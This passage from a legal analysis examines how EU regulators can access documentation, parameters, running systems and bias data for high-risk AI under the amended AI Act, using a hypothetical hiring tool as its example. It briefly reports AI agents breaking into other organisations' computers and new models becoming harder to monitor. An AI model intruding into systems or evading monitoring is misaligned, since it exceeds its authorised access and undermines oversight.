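On the most literal reading, **parameters are neither data nor source code**. The legislators could name models when they meant them, as they did in Annex VII, and the phrase used there already appeared in the European Parliament's amendments, as reproduced in KEI's *New EU AI legislation*. The Act also refers to "parameters, including the weights" in *Recital 104*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and its definition of training data distinguishes the data from the parameters that a developer fits with them. The Commission's draft procedural rules for general-purpose models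 similarly list source code and model weights separately, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* (2026).

The result would be odd, though, because an inspector investigating a face recognition system that has harmed people could demand less access to it than the notified body could before anyone used it.

Article 74(13) could be read to treat a model's parameters as source code. The provision is meant for cases in which tests and documents have failed, and in such a case a neural network's code would rarely help without the parameters. A court might therefore include them, since EU courts often prefer the reading that makes a rule effective. But "source code" ordinarily means text that people write, and a company could fairly object that an order to hand over its most valuable asset needs a clearer legal basis. This reading might also backfire,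 because companies could then argue that trade agreements protecting source code protect parameters too.

Parameters are technical data, and they seem to fall under Article 14(4)(a) of the product-checks law because they determine what a product does. That article covers "data or information on compliance and technical aspects of the product" in any format. Annex IV is much narrower and requires a description of the system, not the system itself, so parameters are not documentation under that annex.

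The main objection to this last reading is that the AI Act takes precedence where it has a specific rule, as Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou explain. A company would argue that Article 74(13) is such a rule. It would be strange to protect the code with two conditions but let an authority have the more revealing parameters without any. The authority could reply that Article 74(13) restricts access only to source code.

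I find the argument from Article 14(4)(a) the most convincing of the three, but an authority need not rely on it alone. It could meet the conditions for source code anyway and cite both provisions in its request. The company would then have to persuade a court that the law gives inspectors no way to access the parameters.

An authority that buys a medical device containing its own model also gets the model's parameters. It may then inspect and reverse-engineer the device under Article 14(4)(j) without first exhausting other procedures, although encryption could make this difficult. The gap in access to parameters matters most for software that runs on the provider's servers. In the hiring example, the firm doesn't hold the language model's parameters, so it couldn't hand them over even if ordered to.

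### Is there a right to query the running system?

Researchers disagree about what the Act already allows. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, read Article 74(12) as granting access to data sets, which normally doesn't let a regulator feed new data to a model and check its responses. They contrast this with Article 92, which lets the Commission request API access to general-purpose models. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) compares disclosure rules in several jurisdictions. Its entry for high-risk systems under the Act lists documentation, plus the model and its training data "on request or in some cases".

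Rawal and colleagues seem to be right about Article 74(12) itself. The API it mentions is a means of reaching the documentation and the data sets. Such an API could return stored CVs, for example, which is different from letting a regulator run the system to score new ones.

Besides Article 74(12) of the AI Act, authorities can use Article 14(4)(j) of the Market Surveillance Regulation, which lets them acquire a sample of a product and inspect it. The AI Act treats AI systems as products for this purpose. For an online service, the only possible sample is an account, which an authority can inspect only by using it. Under Article 74(13) of the AI Act, authorities are expected to consider testing before they ask for code, which suggests that they can test the system. A company might argue that the paragraph means tests on the data it has already supplied. The wording allows this reading, but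 it would leave the authority dependent on the provider's choice of test cases.

The inspector in the hiring example is therefore probably entitled to submit her 200 pairs of CVs, but it is less certain that she can make the firm help her. As an ordinary customer, she may hit a limit on the number of applications, and she can't test the version the firm sold a year earlier. If the firm suspects who she is, it could also give her account a better-behaved version. A special test account with access to old versions would avoid these problems. The best basis for demanding one is probably Article 14(4)(a), which mentions access to embedded software, but a firm could reply that software on its own servers isn't embedded.

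The distinction matters more for systems that aren't for sale. If a welfare agency commissioned its own software, for example, the authority can't obtain it under a cover identity. It would have to inspect the agency or persuade the agency and the provider to cooperate. No court has decided whether the agency and the provider must run the authority's own test cases.

Rawal and colleagues developed a method for explaining outputs when a regulator cannot query the system, so their work looks more useful if the Act is read narrowly. The method uses the system's past inputs and outputs to learn which features best predict the outputs. SHAP, a widely used alternative, by default makes 500 extra queries for every output it explains.

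Rawal and colleagues tried their method on a CV filter that used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano to pick out IT workers. They added each person's race, gender and political orientation to the data, although the filter had not received these as separate inputs. None of the three helped much in predicting the filter's choices.

An authority could apply such a method to logs without the firm's help if it has the inputs and outputs. But a feature can predict a score without causing it. For example, people with career gaps may score lower because they also have fewer years of experience. To test whether the gap itself lowers the score, the inspector has to be able to submit her own CVs and change only the gap.

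### Can an authority recheck a bias test?

To find out whether its tool disadvantages an ethnic minority, the firm needs to know which test applicants belong to that minority. Article 4a gives providers and deployers limited permission to use such sensitive data for this purpose. The same rules apply to data on health and religion but not to data on sex or age, so an authority can recheck a comparison of men and women without facing these restrictions.

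Two conditions in Article 4a are hard to reconcile with "full access" to the testing data. One bans access by "other parties". The other requires the provider to delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the data's retention period ends, whichever comes first.

A firm could argue that the authority is another party. Article 4a makes no exception for inspectors and authorises only providers and deployers to process the data. Regulation 2019/1020 also requires authorities to respect data protection rules when they use their powers.

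The authority could reply that Article 4a limits what a company may do with the data for its own purposes, whereas Article 74(12) imposes a separate duty towards a supervisor and has no exception for sensitive data. Otherwise, a company could withhold evidence of discrimination from the authority because it had collected that evidence lawfully.

Each side can cite the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main law on personal data. Its definition of a "third party" includes public authorities, but its definition of a "recipient" excludes authorities that receive data in a particular inquiry. Article 4a uses neither term. The authority's reading seems more sensible to me, since the condition is presumably meant to stop sensitive data from spreading, and inspectors have a duty of confidentiality.

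No court or guideline has settled the point, and the legislators had a chance to settle it in 2026 but did not. Recital 9 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) describes detecting bias as a substantial public interest, then carries over the conditions from the old Article 10(5) without mentioning inspections.

Deletion is the harder problem, because the data can't be recovered even if the authority wins the legal argument. Suppose the firm discovers in January 2028 that its tool gives lower scores to applicants of North African origin. It retrains the tool, tests it again and deletes the data, as the law requires. When the authority asks for the data in 2029, the firm has nothing to hand over. If the first test had found no bias to correct, the firm could have kept the data until the end of the retention period. The evidence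 may therefore be deleted sooner if the tool was biased.

The firm will still have its signed test report, its record of why it needed the sensitive data, and probably the totals for each group. An inspector can use the totals to check the arithmetic, but not to check how the firm chose the people it counted. Suppose the report shows that the corrected tool recommended 310 of 1,000 majority applicants (31%) and 270 of 900 minority applicants (30%), but the firm had removed 100 minority applicants before the test because the tool couldn't read their foreign diplomas. If the firm had counted them as rejected, the minority rate would have been 27%. An inspector might notice the missing applicants if she had the individual records, but from the totals alone she could only guess that anyone had been left out.

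If the data still exist, a supervised rerun could avoid the dispute over "other parties". The firm would repeat the test while the inspector watches, and she would see the test code, the number of people excluded and the totals, but not any individual's ethnicity. If the firm has deleted the data, the authority can run a new test with volunteers who state their own ethnic origin, or with invented CVs under names common in different ethnic groups. Both options need access to the running tool, and both measure the version the firm lets her use, which may not be the one that rejected people in 2028.

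## High-risk systems built on general-purpose models

A firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's language model has its instructions to the model, its test results and the scores, but these are only part of what an inspector may want to see. The firm probably doesn't know what text the model's developer trained it on, or whether the developer checked how the model treats people with career gaps. If the developer has retired the version that scored applicants in 2028, the firm can't rerun the scoring.

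| What the inspector wants | Who holds it | Where she might get it |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions that the tool sends to the model | The firm | The firm |
| The date on which the model changed | The model company, and the firm if the company announced it | The firm |
| Tests of how the model treats different groups | The model company | The firm, if its contract covers them, or the AI Office |
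| A working copy of the 2028 model | The model company, if it kept one | Possibly the AI Office |
| The model's parameters | The model company, or the firm if it runs a downloaded model | The firm if it has them, otherwise possibly the AI Office |

### What the supplier owes the firm

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies part of it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act (European Commission, *Article 25*). In the hiring example, the model company might promise to share its bias tests, announce new versions a month ahead and keep the old version available for a year.

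The Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of things a third party might supply. The original list already included components, and CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, took these to include models. The addition may therefore have mainly clarified an existing duty. The new fine matters more, because a company that breaches Article 25(4) now risks the same maximum fine as a provider that breaches its main duties.

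The duty binds both sides, so on a literal reading a firm whose supplier refuses to sign is also in breach. But the maximum fine is €240,000 for the firm in the hiring example, compared with €600 million (3% of turnover) for a model company with a turnover of €20 billion. The supplier's larger potential fine gives a small customer an argument for signing that it would otherwise lack.

A company that builds a high-risk system on another company's model may still get little help from that supplier. The Act leaves the parties to decide what is "necessary", and a large supplier could offer every customer the same standard terms and insist that they are enough. The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms, which would at least give small firms something to cite in negotiations. The help must also reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so no agreement can oblige a supplier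 to explain something about its model that nobody knows how to explain.

It is unclear who would impose the fine. The Commission's exclusive powers over model providers cover Chapter V of the Act, according to Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*. Article 25 is in Chapter III, so a national authority could claim the right to fine a model company that refuses an agreement. The company would presumably cite recital 31 of the European Union's amending regulation, which gives the Commission exclusive competence "as regards general-purpose AI models" without mentioning a chapter. The duty starts in December 2027 for hiring tools, so the question is still theoretical.

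CERRE points out that supply chains also have more links than the Act's roles suggest. The firm might buy access from a cloud company, which resells a model that a consultancy has adapted. The firm can make an agreement with the cloud company, but the developer that trained the model may never have heard of the firm.

Chapter V separately requires model providers to document their models for the businesses that build on them. Those businesses can already report problems through a channel opened by the AI Office. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Mätzler, lists this channel among several new reporting tools.

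### Open models and repurposed chatbots

The agreement duty does not apply to third parties that publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence. This exemption covers an open-source program that extracts text from CVs, for example, but not a general-purpose model, even if its developer lets anyone download the parameters.

The difference is reasonable because the model may determine the score and the text extractor rarely does. But a developer that publishes a model often doesn't know who uses it, and the Act doesn't explain how it should make an agreement with users it can't identify. Accepting the licence might count as an agreement, though open-source licences typically promise no help.

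If a firm runs an open model on its own servers, it has the parameters and can preserve the exact version that scored each applicant. But the inspector may find nobody who will answer questions about the model's training data.

Article 25 also covers employers who use an ordinary chatbot instead of a specialist tool to rank applicants. This changes the chatbot's purpose, so the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. The chatbot's maker must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the employer targeted access for testing.

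The maker is exempt from these obligations if it has "clearly specified" that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use would probably be enough. The exemption is fair to a company that doesn't want to supply hiring systems, but it leaves the employer with a provider's duties and hardly any of the information needed to fulfil them. An inspector would have an easy case against the employer but would learn very little about the chatbot.

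Article 25(4) has no such exception, so a model company that doesn't want to assist the makers of hiring tools would have to stop supplying them.

### Asking the AI Office about a model

The inspector in the earlier example submitted 200 pairs of CVs and found that a two-year career gap lowers an applicant's score by eight points. She has seen the firm's code, which contains no such penalty, so it must come from the language model. The firm forwards a short summary of the model that doesn't mention career gaps, and the company that built the model declines to tell her more.

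Article 75(3) of the AI Act applies when a national authority can't conclude its investigation of a high-risk system because it lacks information about a general-purpose model, "despite having made all appropriate efforts" to get it. The authority can then send the AI Office a reasoned request, "by which access to that information shall be enforced". The Office must reply without delay, and within 30 days at most.

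However, the AI Office has to supply only the information that it "considers to be relevant" to whether the system complies. If the inspector asks for the full bias tests and receives a summary, she can hardly argue that the rest is relevant, because she hasn't seen it. The provision also covers only "information", which may not include a login that would let her rerun her CVs on the 2028 model.

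Thirty days is enough for the Office to forward documents it already has, but it leaves very little time to demand new ones from a model company, read them and pass them on, especially if the company objects.

The inspector might do better to leave the firm to solve the problem. The firm must demonstrate that its tool conforms, and the Act makes no exception for facts that only a supplier knows. She could find that the firm has not done this and order a correction. This would be quicker, but it would punish a small firm for its supplier's secrecy. It would also help model companies that sell their own hiring tools, since they never have this difficulty.

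### What the AI Office can demand from model companies

The Office's answer to the inspector depends on what information it can obtain. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to use two powers of access over general-purpose models, neither of which depends on the delayed high-risk rules.

Article 91 of the Act lets the European Commission demand the documentation that model providers must keep, and any further information it needs to assess whether a provider complies. If that is insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, which are risks of serious harm across the EU from the most capable models. The Commission may appoint independent experts for these evaluations and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, "including source code".

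The Office must consult the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives, before an evaluation. A national authority may have to exhaust other tests before it asks for the source code of a high-risk system, but the Office can ask for source code without doing so. If a provider refuses access or gives misleading answers, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

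Except where systemic risk is involved, both powers exist to check the model's provider, but the inspector wants to know about the hiring tool. A provider can meet all of its duties under Chapter V and still supply a model that marks people down for career gaps. The provider could object that the Office has no right to demand evidence for a case against someone else.

Three provisions of the Act count against that objection. Article 75(3) requires the Office to enforce access, which would mean little if it had no power to do so. Article 88 lets national authorities ask the Commission to use its powers over models where this is necessary and proportionate. Article 91 covers compliance with the whole Act, which from December 2027 includes the company's duty to help the firm. Together these provisions make a convincing case for handing over documents, but the case for a full evaluation of the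 model because of one hiring tool looks weaker.

So far the Office has mostly asked for information. Mätzler reported that it sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August 2026. Despite the title, Article 91 obliges the provider to reply, and Stan (2026) noted in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine a company for refusing.

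More than 30 providers received requests, some about safety and security and others about copyright and transparency, according to Cornelißen. In October the Commission disclosed that it had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. The Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act covered the incidents.

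The Commission later asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

These subjects are serious but have little to do with career gaps. Unless the Office broadens its interests, it may have nothing useful on file when the inspector writes to it in 2029.

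The information it does have may also be unverified. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the powers over models as escalating from requesting documents to conducting evaluations to issuing orders, including orders to withdraw a model. The reported requests belong to the first stage. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing models from both companies by 10 September, though Cornelißen doesn't link those tests to Article 92.

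Uuk summarises an open letter in which three civil-society organisations urged the EU to follow its requests with evaluations where needed. They warned that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, which the EU needs the capacity to check. Without such checks, an inspector who doubts a model company's account may receive the same account from the EU.

### When the AI Office supervises the tool itself

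Article 75(1) gives the AI Office exclusive competence over a system based on a general-purpose model if the same provider developed both, or if their providers belong to the same undertaking, which in EU law can include several companies under common control. In these cases, national authorities have no power over the provider.

The 2024 text, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems*, applied only when the same provider developed both the model and the system. A corporate group might have avoided it by having one subsidiary build the model and another build the system. The 2024 text also didn't describe the AI Office's powers as exclusive.

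The 2026 version makes exceptions for the following systems, which stay with national authorities even if one group makes everything:

- systems related to products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices;
- systems for critical infrastructure;
- systems provided by police or border authorities, or by financial institutions in direct connection with their financial services;
- systems for the administration of justice.

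The wording on police covers only systems "provided by" a police force, which would include one the force developed for itself but apparently not one it bought. If a model company builds face recognition on its own model and sells it to the police, the Office would supervise the company and a national authority would supervise the police.

The Office also has sole authority over AI that is part of an online platform or search engine that the Commission has designated as very large under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The four exceptions do not apply to such AI. In both cases, the European Data Protection Supervisor remains responsible for systems that EU institutions provide or use.

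For the hiring tool, the supervisor therefore depends on who sells it and where it runs.

| Situation | Who supervises the tool's provider | Who supervises the employer |
|---|---|---|
| The firm builds the tool on an unrelated company's model | National authority | National authority |
| The model's maker, or its subsidiary, sells the tool | AI Office | National authority |
| The model's maker uses its own tool to hire its own staff | AI Office | AI Office |
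| The tool is part of a very large professional network | AI Office | National authority, unless the employer belongs to the same group |

If the tool's provider also made the model, it can't blame another company for missing information. The AI Office can question the provider about the model and the tool together, which is an advantage. But the national inspector loses the power to investigate the provider, even if every complaint comes from the inspector's own country.

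She can ask the Office to take up the case. Under Article 75(2a), she must send the request through her country's single point of contact for the Act, name the company, describe the suspected breach and give "well-founded and sufficient reasons". The Office then has up to four months to announce whether it will act, and must give reasons if it won't.

Her 200 pairs of CVs would be ideal evidence for such a request. It is less clear whether she is still allowed to run the test on her own initiative, since testing the tool looks like supervising its provider. She could probably avoid that question by asking the employer, whom she still supervises, to submit the CVs through its own account.

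If the model company bought the firm during her investigation, competence would seem to pass to the AI Office, but Article 75 has no rule for pending cases.

Tools on large platforms raise a separate problem. Recital 32 of the amending regulation makes the platform's risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act the starting point for assessing its AI. But officials need the company's agreement to use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other. The Commission could already hold evidence from the Digital Services Act that a tool treats women unfairly, but need the company's consent to use that evidence under the AI Act.

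### The Office's powers over systems

For the systems it supervises, the AI Office has all the powers of a national market surveillance authority. Articles 75a to 75d define some of these powers in more detail and add others.

The Office can ask for documents, data sets or source code by simple request or by decision. A company may ignore a simple request, but if it answers, it must not give incorrect or misleading information. A decision obliges the company to answer, though the company can challenge it before the EU's Court of Justice. A decision is safer if the Office expects the company to leave things out.

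Officials can inspect a company remotely or on site. They may enter its premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with help from the police if the company obstructs them. Where national law requires a judge's approval, the judge may check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive but may not review whether the inspection is necessary. Remote inspection may matter more in practice for a company that keeps its engineers and servers in California, because officials would find little to inspect on site in Europe.

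| Power | AI Office | National authority |
|---|---|---|
| Order access to a system and explanations of it | Express power | No express power |
| Obtain source code | Under the conditions in Article 74(13) | Under the same conditions |
| Order a company to keep data and documents | Express power | General powers or national law |
| Impose daily penalties until a company complies | Up to 5% of average daily turnover | Depends on national law |

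The Office may also appoint independent experts and auditors, including people from national authorities. A company under investigation can offer commitments, and the Office may make them binding and close the case. Before finding a breach, the Office must send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond. If it then finds a breach, it can order corrections and impose fines, and it must publish its decision.

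The daily penalties matter because delay is often a company's best defence. A company with an annual turnover of €3.65 billion averages €10 million a day, so at 5% of daily turnover it would pay up to €500,000 for each day it withheld access. After 219 days, the total would equal the maximum fine for breaching a provider's main duties, which is 3% of annual turnover. The wording could be clearer about whether the 5% refers to daily or annual turnover, but 5% of annual turnover for each day of delay would be absurd.

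The most valuable addition, in Article 75a(6), lets the Office order companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". The Office can do this without exhausting other tests first. Read naturally, access to a system includes running it, and since a model is part of the system, there is a good argument that access includes the parameters too. For source code, a company could still insist on the conditions in Article 74(13), because recital 33 forbids the Office from using a related general power to avoid such limits.

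The right to explanations is limited by what the company itself understands. If the Office asks why a career gap lowers a score by eight points, the engineers can describe how they trained the model and what they instructed it to value, but they may not know the answer. They would have to admit that to the regulator, and the admission could be useful evidence of how well the company manages its risks.

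The new power also weakens the position of national authorities. The Office has it "in addition to" the powers of a market surveillance authority, which suggests that those powers don't already include it. A firm could make this argument when refusing to give a national inspector a test account. The inspector could reply that the 2026 amendment was partly meant to clarify existing powers, as recital 33 indicates. She could also point out that her right to acquire and examine a sample is unchanged, but that right never clearly obliged the firm to help her.

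This division of powers is hard to justify. When one company makes both the model and the tool, it holds all the information, and the supervisor has an express right of access. National inspectors have weaker powers, even though they handle the cases where the information is split between companies. Parliament and the Council could remove much of the difference by also giving national authorities the power in Article 75a(6), but an order to the tool's maker would still not give them access to a model that belongs to someone else.

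## Fundamental-rights authorities and the limits set by secrecy

A woman who suspects that a hiring tool marked her down for raising children will probably complain to an equality body rather than a market surveillance authority. Equality bodies enforce discrimination law, but many may lack the staff to examine software. Article 77 of the AI Act entitles them, and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights, to material that the Act requires companies to produce.

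Each member state decides which bodies qualify and publishes a list. Austria's list, on Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence* page, includes the national ombudsman board and the data protection authority. Ireland named nine bodies. Belgium, Germany and Spain each named more than 20, according to the Greek digital-rights group Homo Digitalis (2025). The group thinks the number has more to do with how a country organises its government than with how well it respects rights. For systems that EU institutions use, the European Data Protection Supervisor has published a separate list, which includes the European Ombudsman (EDPS, 2026).

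### From direct requests to an intermediary

The 2026 amendment changed whom these bodies have to ask. The table compares the original article, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, with the text now in force.

| | 2024 text | Amended text |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the body asks | Anyone who holds the documents, including the provider or deployer | The market surveillance authority |
| What it can obtain | Documentation created or maintained under the Act | "Any information or documentation" created or maintained under the Act |
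| Which systems | High-risk systems under Annex III | No such limit |
| Format | Accessible language and format | Accessible language and machine-readable format, sent electronically |
| What the market surveillance authority must do | Nothing, though the body had to tell it about the request | Grant access, asking the provider or deployer where necessary, "without undue delay" |

The amendment entered into force six days before Article 77 began to apply, so no public body was ever able to use the direct power.

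The new text is broader in some respects. It extends to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, a change that the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) welcomed in its *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note* (2025). The word "information" may also cover an inspector's own test results, which could be more useful to an equality body than anything the provider wrote.

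Recital 36 of the European Union's amending regulation states that the change is meant to clarify which bodies benefit from Article 77 and how they should cooperate with market surveillance authorities. It adds that the bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly. There is also a practical case for an intermediary, because a small firm in a country with more than 20 such bodies could otherwise receive the same request many times, and an inspector who already has the file can forward it.

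Equality bodies and human rights institutions opposed the change while it was still a proposal. Their European networks, Equinet and ENNHRI, issued a joint statement in March 2026, which the Dutch human rights institute, College voor de Rechten van de Mens, sent to the Dutch Senate with its *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (2026). The networks feared that market surveillance authorities would delay requests, filter the information, or lack the capacity or the will to act. After seeing the final text, EDRi and its co-signatories repeated the objection about delay, but accepted that the text was better than one that blocked direct access under other laws.

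In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the data protection authorities welcomed a single point of contact because it would reduce the burden on companies, but warned that making it the only route could be inefficient. They asked the legislators to require answers without undue delay and to make clear that a market surveillance authority only passes requests on and does not judge whether they are necessary or proportionate.

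The legislators adopted the first suggestion but not the second. Under the amended article, a body may have access only where this is "necessary" for its mandate, and the article doesn't specify who decides. A market surveillance authority that has to demand documents from a company in its own name will want to know why the body needs them. It also has a legal reason to ask, since Article 78 allows it to request only strictly necessary data. Even a well-meaning authority therefore seems likely to filter some requests.

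The bodies with the weakest powers of their own could lose the most from the amendment. A data protection authority can still demand information directly under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Equinet and ENNHRI argued that the proposal could conflict with Directive (EU) 2024/1499, which requires member states to give equality bodies effective access to the documents they need to establish discrimination. Under recital 36, the amended article does not affect such national powers, which mostly answers that argument. But this does not help a body with no powers of its own over private companies, which may include an ombudsman who deals only with public administration.

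### An equality body investigates the hiring tool

In April 2029 a warehouse manager complains to an equality body after an employer that uses the hiring tool rejects her. She had spent two years at home with small children. The body suspects indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral criterion puts one sex at a particular disadvantage without a good enough justification. It needs to know how much a career gap reduces an applicant's chances, whether more women than men have such gaps, and whether the employer has a good reason to consider them.

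The equality body begins with the employer, because discrimination law mainly binds employers and its national powers probably cover them. The employer's records show that 30% of the women who applied had a gap of about two years, compared with 10% of the men. But the employer doesn't know how the tool treats gaps, so the equality body asks the market surveillance authority, whose inspector has just tested the tool after the trade union's complaint. She can immediately send the result, which shows that a two-year gap lowers an applicant's score by eight points on average.

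If she had no such result, she would have to request documents from the firm, or from her counterpart if the firm were in another member state. The data protection authorities wanted the amendment to set out how cross-border requests should work. The final text requires authorities to assist each other but contains no procedure. Delay can be damaging because the firm may lawfully delete its logs after six months and some countries give a rejected applicant only a few months to bring a claim.

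Eight points is still not proof that anyone lost an interview. Under Article 77(3), which the Omnibus left unchanged, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of a high-risk system if the documentation is "insufficient to ascertain" whether someone has breached fundamental-rights law. The request must give reasons. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler (2025) point out in *Article 77. Powers of authorities protecting fundamental rights* that the body must first have received the documentation and found it inadequate, and that Article 77 does not specify what kind of test the body can require.

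IHREC sensibly proposed treating documentation as "insufficient" if it lacks facts needed to assess a breach, such as error rates for protected groups, or if a lawyer without technical training couldn't understand it. Otherwise a firm could block a request for a test by supplying 3,000 pages of unusable documentation.

The market surveillance authority must run the test with the "close involvement" of the body that asked for it. In a draft note on Article 77, which an AI Board subgroup was due to discuss in December 2025, this meant consulting the body on the test plan, naming a contact person and sharing detailed results. IHREC wanted involvement at every stage. It also wanted maximum time limits, because the Act requires only that the test take place within a "reasonable time".

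The equality body's involvement matters most in the design of the test. The suspected disadvantage comes from the career gap, so the equality body would ask the inspector to score the same 1,000 applications with and without a two-year gap. An inspector working alone might instead submit identical CVs under men's and women's names, find no difference in the scores, and conclude that the tool is fair, even though this test can't detect the effect of a gap.

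Suppose 30% of the applications reach the employer's cut-off without the gap and 12% reach it with the gap. If men and women are otherwise equally qualified, the share of each group that reaches the cut-off is:

- women: 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 12% = 24.6%
- men: 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 12% = 28.2%

For every 1,000 applicants of each sex, 36 fewer women than men would reach the cut-off. A court might not consider this a particular disadvantage, but the equality body now has a figure to argue from without anyone having had to explain how the language model arrives at a score.

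Discrimination law also helps a claimant who faces an opaque system. Once she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. In the 1989 *Danfoss* case, the EU Court of Justice applied this idea to a pay system that employees couldn't understand. If women's average pay was lower across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to show that the system didn't discriminate. An employer that uses a hiring tool nobody can explain may face a similar burden of proof.

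Article 77(3) also bears on the dispute over whether an inspector may query a running system. It obliges the inspector to organise a test "through technical means", and it would make little sense to impose that duty on an authority that had no right to test. This strengthens the case for interpreting the inspector's other powers broadly, but the article still doesn't require the firm to provide an account, an old version of the system or an engineer.

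The route is less clear if the company that made the language model also sells the tool, because the AI Office then supervises the provider. The equality body should presumably write to the Office. But information that the Office collects under Article 75a may be used "only for the purpose of this Regulation", and a company could object that a discrimination case has a different purpose. The better answer is that Article 77 is part of the same regulation and exists to provide evidence for such cases, but the legislators could easily have made this explicit.

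### What authorities must keep secret

Companies often respond to a request for information by claiming that the information is a trade secret. This is usually a weak defence against an authority acting under the AI Act, because Article 78 is written on the assumption that authorities will hold trade secrets, and it regulates what they do with them.

Article 78 requires the Commission, market surveillance authorities, notified bodies and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, expressly including source code. They must also protect inspections and investigations, public and national security, criminal and administrative proceedings, and classified information. Article 77(4) extends these duties to equality bodies and the other fundamental-rights authorities. The protection of trade secrets has exceptions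 taken from the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, such as revealing wrongdoing in the public interest.

The Act tells authorities to protect source code, which would make little sense if providers could refuse access on grounds of trade secrecy. The Trade Secrets Directive also leaves intact the rules that require companies to disclose information to public authorities. Secrecy does affect access in limited ways. A notified body's access to a model remains subject to trade-secret law, access to source code has its own conditions, and Article 78(2) allows authorities to request only what is "strictly necessary". A firm can cite that phrase to argue for a narrower request, but not to withhold something the authority needs.

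Authorities may still exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. They may share confidential material with regulators outside the EU if an agreement guarantees adequate secrecy. They must secure the data they collect and delete it once it is no longer needed for its original purpose. Deletion is a sensible protection for job applicants, but it could make it harder for an authority to build a collection of models and test results to compare with later cases.

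The inspector in the hiring example would like to publish her findings, and it is safer for her to report her own measurement of the eight-point penalty than to quote the firm's instructions to the model. Any customer could have made the same measurement, so it is hard to call the result a secret. Outside tests therefore have an advantage over documents, regardless of accuracy, because other people can see and criticise the results.

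Secrecy can also obstruct a case after the authority has obtained access. Suppose the AI Office sends the inspector a confidential bias test belonging to the company that supplies the language model. She wants to use it against the firm that sells the hiring tool. The firm has a right to answer the evidence, but she may breach Article 78 by showing the firm its supplier's test. If she doesn't show it, a court may refuse to rely on the test.

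In cases that the AI Office handles itself, the new Article 75d lets the company under investigation see the Office's file under negotiated terms that protect business secrets. If the parties can't agree on terms, the Office sets them. These rules don't prevent the Office from disclosing what it needs to prove a breach. The Act has no equivalent for national authorities, which must rely on national procedure.

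### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The EU Court of Justice dealt with a similar conflict under data protection law in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-information company, had rated the customer insufficiently creditworthy in an automated assessment. The customer wanted to know how the assessment worked. Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

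The Court held that the company had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access where it would endanger a business secret. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person requesting access may see.

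The judgment interprets the GDPR, so it doesn't settle what a market surveillance authority can demand under the AI Act, and it doesn't relax that Act's conditions for access to source code. But its reasoning about secrecy should apply there too. The Court expected a public authority to examine the alleged secret even when the dispute was about whether a private individual could see it, so it would be strange if a company could use the same secret to keep an inspector from examining its system.

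The Court's standard for an explanation applies less well to inspections, because it concerns what a customer can understand. A formula that is useless to a rejected applicant may be what an inspector wants. The firm could tell the warehouse manager what score the tool would give her CV without the two-year gap. That might satisfy the GDPR and help her decide whether to sue, but the inspector could not use it to judge whether the tool is accurate for other applicants.

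The right also applies more narrowly than the inspector's powers, because it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. An employer might argue that a recruiter made the decision. That argument has been weaker since the Court's *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 (C-634/21), which treated a credit score as an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply if recruiters almost always follow the hiring tool's score. An equality body could then help an applicant claim an explanation without involving the market surveillance authority.

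### Police, migration and asylum systems

Registration is more secret for AI that police, border, immigration and asylum authorities use. Providers and the agencies that use these systems register them in a section of the EU database that only the Commission and the responsible supervisors can open. Unlike public entries, these leave out the description of the system's data and logic, the instructions for use, and the agency's summary of its fundamental-rights assessment. Fundamental-rights authorities have no direct access to this section, which the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) complained about.

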